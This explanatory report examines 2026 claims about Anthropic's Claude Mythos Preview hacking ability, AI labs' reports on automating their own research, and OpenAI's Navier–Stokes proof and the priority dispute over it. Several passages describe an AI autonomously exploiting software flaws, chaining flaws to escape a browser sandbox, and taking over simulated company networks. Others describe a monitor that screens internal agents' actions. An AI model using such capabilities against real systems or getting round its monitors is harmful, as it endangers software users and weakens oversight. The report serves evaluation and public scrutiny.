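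The gain in exploiting flaws is much larger than the gain in reproducing known ones, which fits Anthropic's account of what worried it. The difference also helps to answer Newport's point in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500 zero-days. Finding flaws was not new, but Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to exploit them without help.

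### Missing error rates and comparisons

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said Anthropic had left out the facts needed to judge its main claim. According to Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026), she asked for the rate of false positives (reports of flaws that aren't there), a comparison with existing security tools, and the amount of human review. Mashable repeatedly asked Anthropic about these concerns and got no reply.

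flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* points out that the cybersecurity chapter of the system card gives neither a false-positive rate nor a count of the zero-days. Carlini and colleagues partly address the question of false positives in their post. They looked mainly for errors in how programs use memory, because a standard tool can confirm these automatically. They had found no false positives in FFmpeg, and all 112 reports from the earlier Opus 4.6 that they had sent to Firefox's developers were genuine. This evidence doesn't cover other kinds of flaw.

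The card's cybersecurity tests compare Mythos Preview with other AI models, not with conventional tools. The model found a flaw in FFmpeg that those tools had missed, but one example can't show how often this happens or how often the tools find something the model misses.

Anthropic had disclosed more about human review than Khlaaf's criticism suggests. Carlini and colleagues state in their post that professional reviewers check every report before it goes to a developer, but they don't give the hours this took or the number of reports rejected. They also write that Anthropic engineers without security training asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. Khlaaf thought the same post showed that users needed expertise, which Anthropic played down in its marketing.

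*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie, explained why the error rate matters. Other researchers had found that similar models catch nearly every real bug but also report convincing flaws in correct code. A user would need an expert to sort the results, which would make such a model much less useful to an amateur attacker.

### Findings after human review

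Anthropic published error rates on 22 May, in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Excerpts from skybrian (2026), in *Project Glasswing*, and longform.social give its figures for open-source software, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives the numbers reported and fixed:

| Stage reached by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model estimated it had found | 23,019 |
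| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Reviewed by people | about 1,750 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 |
| Confirmed as fixed | 97 |

The number of reports reviewed can be calculated from Anthropic's percentages, and the company's projections imply that the reviewers were checking reports the model had rated high or critical. If so, about 9% of these reports were false alarms, and another 28% described real flaws that were less serious than the model had rated them. The severity ratings were considerably less accurate than the 89% agreement in April would suggest, so the first 198 reports may have been unusually good.

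These results partly answer Khlaaf's first question. But the model had already screened the reports itself, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many false alarms it raised before that screening.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, examined Anthropic's public list five months into the project. It found 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects, and even more findings marked as withdrawn or duplicate. This made it doubt Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of reports were genuine. The claim could still be accurate, because a duplicate may be a real flaw that someone else had already reported. But such flaws are not the new discoveries that Anthropic had advertised.

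By May, developers had fixed only 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. A simpler explanation is that developers had too many reports to deal with. Anthropic said several had told it they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

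David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, predicted in April that more discoveries wouldn't change much. "We've never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Fortune (2026), adding that the industry had many that it did not fix. Anthropic wrote in May that security now depended on how quickly people could verify, report and repair flaws. Attackers don't have to wait for any of these steps, so a long list of unfixed flaws is dangerous even if Lindner is right.

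### Accounts from Cloudflare, Mozilla, XBOW and curl

The Glasswing partners also searched their own software, and Anthropic reported that together they found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. Partners received free use of the model and appeared in its publicity, but companies usually have little to gain from exaggerating the number of serious flaws in their own products.

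Mozilla reported 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. *The Scariest Thing About Anthropic Is How Well they make Fear Resonate*, a blog post by the security company Ontinue, calls the case "a study in headline arithmetic". The count alone doesn't show how many of the flaws an attacker could use. The increase was still large. Gwern's *‘Claude Mythos AI’ directory* summarises Mozilla as reporting more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined.

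The security company XBOW ran its own evaluation and, The Decoder reports, confirmed the model's strength at analysing source code.

The result was much less impressive for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, in which the model reported five vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, relaying an account by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Live in the Future counts four false positives, apparently including the ordinary bug, and describes the real flaw as low-severity. It quotes Stenberg calling the excitement about Mythos "primarily marketing", because other AI tools had already led to hundreds of fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

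Those fixes may also explain why Mythos Preview found so little, since they had removed the easier flaws. The model was wrong in most of its five reports, but five reports on one heavily examined program are too few to estimate a general error rate.

### The Firefox test and the smaller models

Schneier and Lie describe the 181 Firefox results as "usable attacks", but the test was easier than attacking a real browser. According to the system card, the model worked on Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs in web pages, inside a test program. The test program lacked Firefox's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, and other protective layers. An exploit that worked in the test would not necessarily have harmed someone using Firefox normally.

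The figure of 181 also counts successful attempts, not different attacks. The model had five tries from each of 50 starting points, so 181 successes out of 250 would be a rate of 72%. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed in the next version of Firefox. Anthropic therefore ran the test again without those two, and Mythos Preview still outperformed the earlier models. Across its tests, Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

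Anthropic disclosed all of this in the card, and the test is still good evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws. Carlini and colleagues separately claim that the model combined four flaws to break out of a browser's protections, including its sandbox. That would answer the objection, but they don't name the browser, so outsiders couldn't check the claim at the time.

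Another objection was that the model might not be unusual. Schneier and Lie write that Aisle, a security company, reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. They don't describe how Aisle ran its tests, which matters because a flaw is much easier to find once someone has published where it is. A fair comparison would give the smaller models whole programs and count their false alarms. Aisle's result still suggests that recognising such flaws didn't require a model as capable as Mythos Preview. It is less relevant to Anthropic's main worry, the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

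### The UK Institute's simulated networks

The best outside evidence on attacks carried out from start to finish comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next-best model.

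The simulation was easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences. However, AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, which a well-funded attacker could exceed.

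Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In the system card, Anthropic reported similar results from outside testing, including the failure, and disclosed that the model had found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

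AISI published further results in May:

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |

The newer version was a later checkpoint, a copy of the model saved after more training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that abilities can jump without a new model release. With only ten attempts, chance could explain some of the difference between three successes and six, but the newer version also solved a network that no model had solved before.

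GPT-5.5 matched the April version on the first network. The two companies' models were also close on AISI's six longest separate tasks, each of which AISI estimated would take an expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth after AISI removed the limit.

In his June post, Schneier wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's networks test attacks on known kinds of weakness, not the search for new flaws in source code, so the results can't confirm or refute his claim. But they show that Mythos Preview was ahead at carrying out attacks in April, and that by May its lead over OpenAI was small or depended on the newer checkpoint.

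### Precaution or publicity

Withholding a model can serve as a demonstration. The developer signals to rivals, customers and governments that it has a powerful model, while preventing most of them from testing it.

OpenAI had done something similar in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text. *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (Kuber, 2026) quotes its reason as "safety and security concerns". OpenAI published a small version at once, then larger ones in stages, and released the full model that November. No obvious disaster followed, but that doesn't prove that the warning was just publicity or that OpenAI was wrong to wait, because in February nobody knew how people would use the model.

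The evidence of danger was stronger for Mythos Preview than for GPT-2. OpenAI had feared that GPT-2 would be used to produce large amounts of convincing false text, which had not yet happened. Mythos Preview had already found flaws that developers then fixed, and AISI confirmed within days that it could take over a simulated network. But OpenAI had released a smaller version of GPT-2 for anyone to examine, while the public could not run any version of Mythos Preview.

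Those who saw the decision as a precaution thought software developers needed time to prepare. Willison (2026) took this view on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The AI commentator Henry Ajder, quoted in an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, found the claims substantial and did not see the decision as "security theatre".

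Khlaaf replied in the same article that withholding the model helped Anthropic's "safety first" image while stopping experts from checking the company's claims. She also suspected that Anthropic wanted to attract investment. Tal Kollender, founder of the security company Remedio, called the announcement "brilliant corporate theater" in Mashable, though she thought the underlying danger was real. Mashable also cites a CNBC report that the heads of the US Federal Reserve and Treasury summoned bank chiefs to an emergency meeting about the model.

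Both motives may have been present, as several of Mashable's experts thought. The danger of complete attacks is a good reason to restrict access, and Anthropic did so even though its own rules did not require it. That danger explains the public campaign less well, because Anthropic could have given the partners access quietly. There were some defensive reasons to speak publicly, since the leak had already revealed the model and organisations outside the programme needed a warning to update their systems. But Anthropic could have given that warning without claiming thousands of serious flaws when people had reviewed only 198 reports.

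Schneier and Lie thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected to a private company deciding which important systems to defend first. Most early partners made widely used software, while specialised software for hospitals, factories and regional banks might have to wait. They proposed extending access to academic researchers and specialists in such fields, and requiring companies to publish overall performance figures. The general public still wouldn't have access to the model, but Anthropic alone wouldn't decide who could examine it.

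### Wider access and rival models

OpenAI soon announced its own restricted security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Schneier and Lie mention in their essay. The timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic's announcement sped up OpenAI's work. By late May, an AISI chart shown by The Decoder included another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, alongside Mythos Preview, and both had completed the 32-step network in their best attempts. Anthropic had warned in April that such abilities would soon spread, and OpenAI's results confirmed this within two months.

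The alarm had also begun to fade. Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) argued on 20 May that using AI systems to look for vulnerabilities was not new. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official now at the security company Halcyon, told Reuters that attackers had "gotten really good without AI", and that some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour. The White House was talking to AI companies about wider use of the technology.

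On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the original 50 or so. Later that month, the company published a joint system card for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to let customers use models this capable at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block dangerous requests.

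On 6 October, Anthropic opened a larger access programme with three tiers. Security professionals who qualify can apply to use its most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, with fewer blocks than other customers face. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier.

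## What AI companies report about automating their own research

Outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview to some extent because Anthropic gave partners and AISI access to it. They have much less evidence for checking a company's report of how much of its own research AI now does, because the work and the records stay inside the company.

Such reports matter to rivals and investors because the gains could compound. If a developer's current model speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and may speed it up further. Investors may conclude that the leader will pull away, and rivals may conclude that they must automate their own research or fall behind. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have reached that point.

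Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, its main account of the subject, in early June 2026. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, had filed confidentially to go public days earlier, and that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing". The timing doesn't make the figures wrong, but the public has few ways to check them. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the evidence on automated AI research "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

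### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. The index rates different kinds of work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. The table shows the August results, with the shares for AL3 and below calculated from Anthropic's totals.

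| Level | Claude's part in the work | Share of AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | None at AL0, and less than "collaborates" above it | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution alone | None |

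The 26% figure, up from less than 1% in February, made headlines. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But "leads" means less on this scale than in ordinary speech, because a person still chooses the task, writes the prompt and supervises.

A scale with steps can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. If much of the work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest gain in Claude's reliability could have raised all of it to AL4 by August. The index doesn't measure speed either. If its shares matched shares of working time, and the 26% now took no time while everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.26)).

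Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A rater that consistently overstates Claude's role would inflate the 26% but would distort the comparison with February less, if the rater and the kind of records stayed the same. Outsiders would need the records to check this, but the records contain Anthropic's research secrets.

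Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were active on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. The low rate is reassuring only if the monitor catches most bad decisions, which the rate alone can't show.

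### The share of code that Claude writes

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly said 90% or more, but that figure included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. This is conservative because the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically.

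The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A fifth of that would be 1.6 times the 2024 amount, so the code not attributed to Claude could still exceed the 2024 total. Claude's rising share therefore doesn't prove that people write less code than before, although one employee told colleagues he or she had written none for about five months.

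Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has modelled what the figure might imply for research. He presents the model as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree. The discussion of his post includes a limiting case in which researchers start by splitting their time equally between coding and other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs the two in fixed proportions. If coding then took no time, they could spend the whole day on the other work, but they would finish only twice as many projects and produce only twice as much code.

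An eightfold increase therefore means the proportions have changed, if the starting split was roughly even. Researchers may be running more experiments for each idea, which could be valuable, or the code may be longer than it needs to be. Anthropic says some of the extra code goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and overdue repairs. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but without Claude, Anthropic might have lived with the errors.

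### Tests of Claude as a researcher

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

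The comparison between models is fair because the task stayed the same. The figure of 52 is much less informative, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic says in a footnote that the figure shouldn't be read as a real-world speed-up in training. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains Claude.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and the agents closed 97%. But the agents had more time, working for 800 hours in total, and used about $18,000 of computing. People also chose the problem and wrote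 the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Choosing what to try next is harder to score. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had made a poor choice, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%. On 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models are improving, but neither set shows how they would compare with researchers on ordinary decisions, because Anthropic selected the moments by how well the person had chosen.

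### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of having an automated research intern by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, it said that it had reached the target "according to our measurements". It uses "intern" to mean a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported the post alongside a call from OpenAI's chief scientist for the industry to slow down.

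OpenAI's definition doesn't specify what share of such tasks a system must complete or how often a person may step in. OpenAI reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with an intern who works "under human direction", but the definition also covers tasks that take several days, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

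Success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify which tasks had succeeded, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If many of the uncertain cases were failures, the true rates would be lower than published.

Other figures in the post measure how much the staff use agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, so, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

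The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. A drop in requests for technical help may be more persuasive evidence. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. Nobody had set targets for these measures, so staff had little reason to manipulate them. Both changes support OpenAI's claim that agents are good at troubleshooting, which is useful but well short of doing research.

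### How well developers judge their own speed

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because of research by METR.

IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes a 2025 trial that METR ran with 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers listed real tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI tools. Most chose Cursor's editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

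Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Because tasks were randomly assigned, the slowdown is unlikely to have come from developers saving the harder ones for AI.

The slowdown is out of date, since those models were far weaker than the ones Anthropic's staff use now, and 16 people working on code they knew very well may not be typical. But the developers also misjudged the effect, and a better model would not obviously correct that. METR (2026) raised the same problem in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, concluding that the report did not adequately support its case on automated research. It thought the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

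### Has research at Anthropic doubled in pace?

Days after announcing the 26%, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of research. According to thezvi's commentary on these results, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

The two findings are compatible. Claude can lead a quarter of the tasks and write most of the code while research as a whole speeds up by much less, because the slowest remaining steps limit the overall speed. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, human code review has become one such bottleneck, and every experiment still needs computing power. The card also set a demanding test, which required the pace to double, stay doubled, and do so because of AI.

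METR has since made its own estimate, for which its staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Its main measurement, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about twice the earlier pace, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

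METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain. If the total acceleration is a doubling, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times if the causes multiply, or 1.8 times if they add. Both figures are just short of the doubling that Anthropic was checking for in the Opus 5.5 card, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below that level.

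The estimate is also far below what the staff reported. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR's own estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones where AI improves fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

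Outsiders couldn't have found this acceleration by testing the models on sale. Anthropic estimated it at 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company may have reason to understate its progress in a risk report, where a large number can bring new obligations. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

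METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it free use of their models. Readers still can't check the result, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Either reason would justify the same deletions, so readers can't tell how much Anthropic withheld for safety and how much to protect its lead.

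## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Outsiders couldn't run the model, but they could check the proof, which OpenAI published with a version in Lean. Two weeks later, few mathematicians doubted the theorem, but mathematicians were unhappy with how OpenAI had come to work on the problem and with the 166-page paper, which hardly anyone could follow.

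### Can a fluid reach infinite speed?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f*, with ∇ · *u* = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is an outside force, such as gravity. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The term (*u* · ∇)*u* describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate energy in ever smaller and faster swirls. The viscosity term, νΔ*u*, spreads the motion out and weakens it.

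For 90 years, nobody could prove which effect dominates as the swirls shrink. In 1934, the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that a fluid that starts out smooth stays smooth for at least a short time, and that a rougher kind of solution, which may have kinks, lasts forever (Hindustan Times, *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*). He could not rule out a "blow-up", in which the speed at some point grows without limit in finite time.

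Infinite speed doesn't require infinite energy. Suppose a swirl shrinks to half its width in every direction while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed rises fourfold, so its energy halves. If each such step takes about as long as the fluid needs to cross the swirl, each step takes a quarter as long as the one before, and infinitely many steps last only 4/3 as long as the first. Showing that the equations permit something like this is the hard part.

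No real fluid could blow up in this way, because real fluids consist of molecules. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says that a blow-up therefore has no immediate practical consequences. A blow-up would show that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even when the motion starts smoothly.

### The four official statements

The Clay Mathematics Institute included the problem among its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, which contains four statements. Proving any one of them counts as a solution.

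| Statement | Space | Outside force | What a proof must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unlimited in all directions | None | Every smooth start stays smooth forever |
| B | A box that repeats in all directions | None | Every smooth start stays smooth forever |
| C | Unlimited in all directions | Smooth force allowed | Some smooth start and force lead to a breakdown |
| D | A box that repeats in all directions | Smooth force allowed | Some smooth start and force lead to a breakdown |

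OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A concerns a fluid with no outside force, so A and C could both be true, and the proof leaves open whether such a fluid can blow up.

Many mathematicians cared more about that question. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* and the magazine's related coverage, most experts usually write the problem without the force, assuming that it doesn't affect whether a blow-up occurs. OpenAI had solved the problem as the Institute wrote it, but not in the form many specialists had in mind.

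### The method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

C and D allow a force *f* but require it to stay smooth. A mathematician could choose any motion that blows up, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over *f*, but that force would normally blow up too. The difficulty is to find a motion whose enormous terms cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches while its core shrinks and speeds up.

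The mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University and Diego Córdoba of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences pioneered this approach. Most researchers in the area were using computers to simulate a likely blow-up and then proving that the errors were small enough not to matter. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, Martínez-Zoroa instead developed a method that did not use computers. Quanta Magazine describes the method as an infinite series of "layers", each a well-behaved solution on its own, that together produce a singularity.

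By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used layers to make a version of the Euler equations blow up. These are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and mathematicians often try ideas on them first. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth, so the result did not meet the prize problem's requirements. OpenAI and its rivals both appear to have closed this gap. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

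### Ten thousand agents and 88 hours

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they set the model to work on all six open ones and a few other problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

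The agents worked in groups and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove A and B, and others C and D. OpenAI also gave the system some "easier" problems, including whether the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to produce a proof that the equations can blow up this way.

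Because of this success, the researchers concentrated on Navier–Stokes. They moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to build on. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the rest. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

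By this account, the agents did the mathematics, but people chose what they worked on and what material they were given. The European Mathematical Society points out in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that OpenAI's own paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.

Published cost estimates differ partly because they cover different amounts of work. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 130 billion output tokens, and all the problems together took about 300 billion.

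| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI executives, on a call with reporters | The Navier–Stokes proof | "Millions of dollars" |
| Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI | Not entirely clear | Several million dollars |
| NPR, from OpenAI's public prices | The Navier–Stokes proof | $6–10 million |
| NPR, from OpenAI's public prices | All the problems | $15–20 million |
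| Simon Willison, from Astra's public prices | All the problems | $15 million |

The executives' figure appeared in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and Bubeck's in Quanta Magazine. The other estimates come from NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) and Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Willison's total works out at $50 per million output tokens, which would put the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. The estimates are broadly consistent, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what its internal model costs to run. A public price includes any profit the company makes, and an unreleased model may need more computing per token than Astra. Either way, the computing cost more than the $1 million prize, which OpenAI says it does not intend to claim.

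### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The rumour concerned two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent most of a year working together, without their employers' involvement, to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and kept their drafts in Codex throughout. On 15 August they found a blow-up of the Euler equations with a smooth outside force, the case that Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* calls the forced Euler problem. They had checked it in Lean by 22 August.

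The pair had intended to spend weeks making the proof readable. Instead, Buckmaster released three papers just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and apologised for one that "can only be described as AI slop". He said they had to publish early because OpenAI had learned of their progress.

Buckmaster also said he had written to an OpenAI mathematician on 3 September, while the agents were still working, to say that he and Alpöge had results they would post shortly. The mathematician asked for details "to avoid competing here" and offered computing power. On 6 September, after the Lean check, OpenAI told Buckmaster about its proof. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* summarises the two offers he says he then received. The pair could publish their Euler result and OpenAI would follow with Navier–Stokes the next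 day, or Buckmaster could write up the Navier–Stokes result alone, crediting OpenAI's model and leaving out Alpöge. He refused both. When he threatened to go public, he says, Bubeck asked why he would want to ruin his career.

Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and denied asking for Alpöge's removal. OpenAI accepts that the pair solved forced Euler first, and says it offered a simultaneous release and a joint announcement recognising their priority. OpenAI's later Euler result is stronger in one respect, because it needs no force and a force of zero counts as a smooth force.

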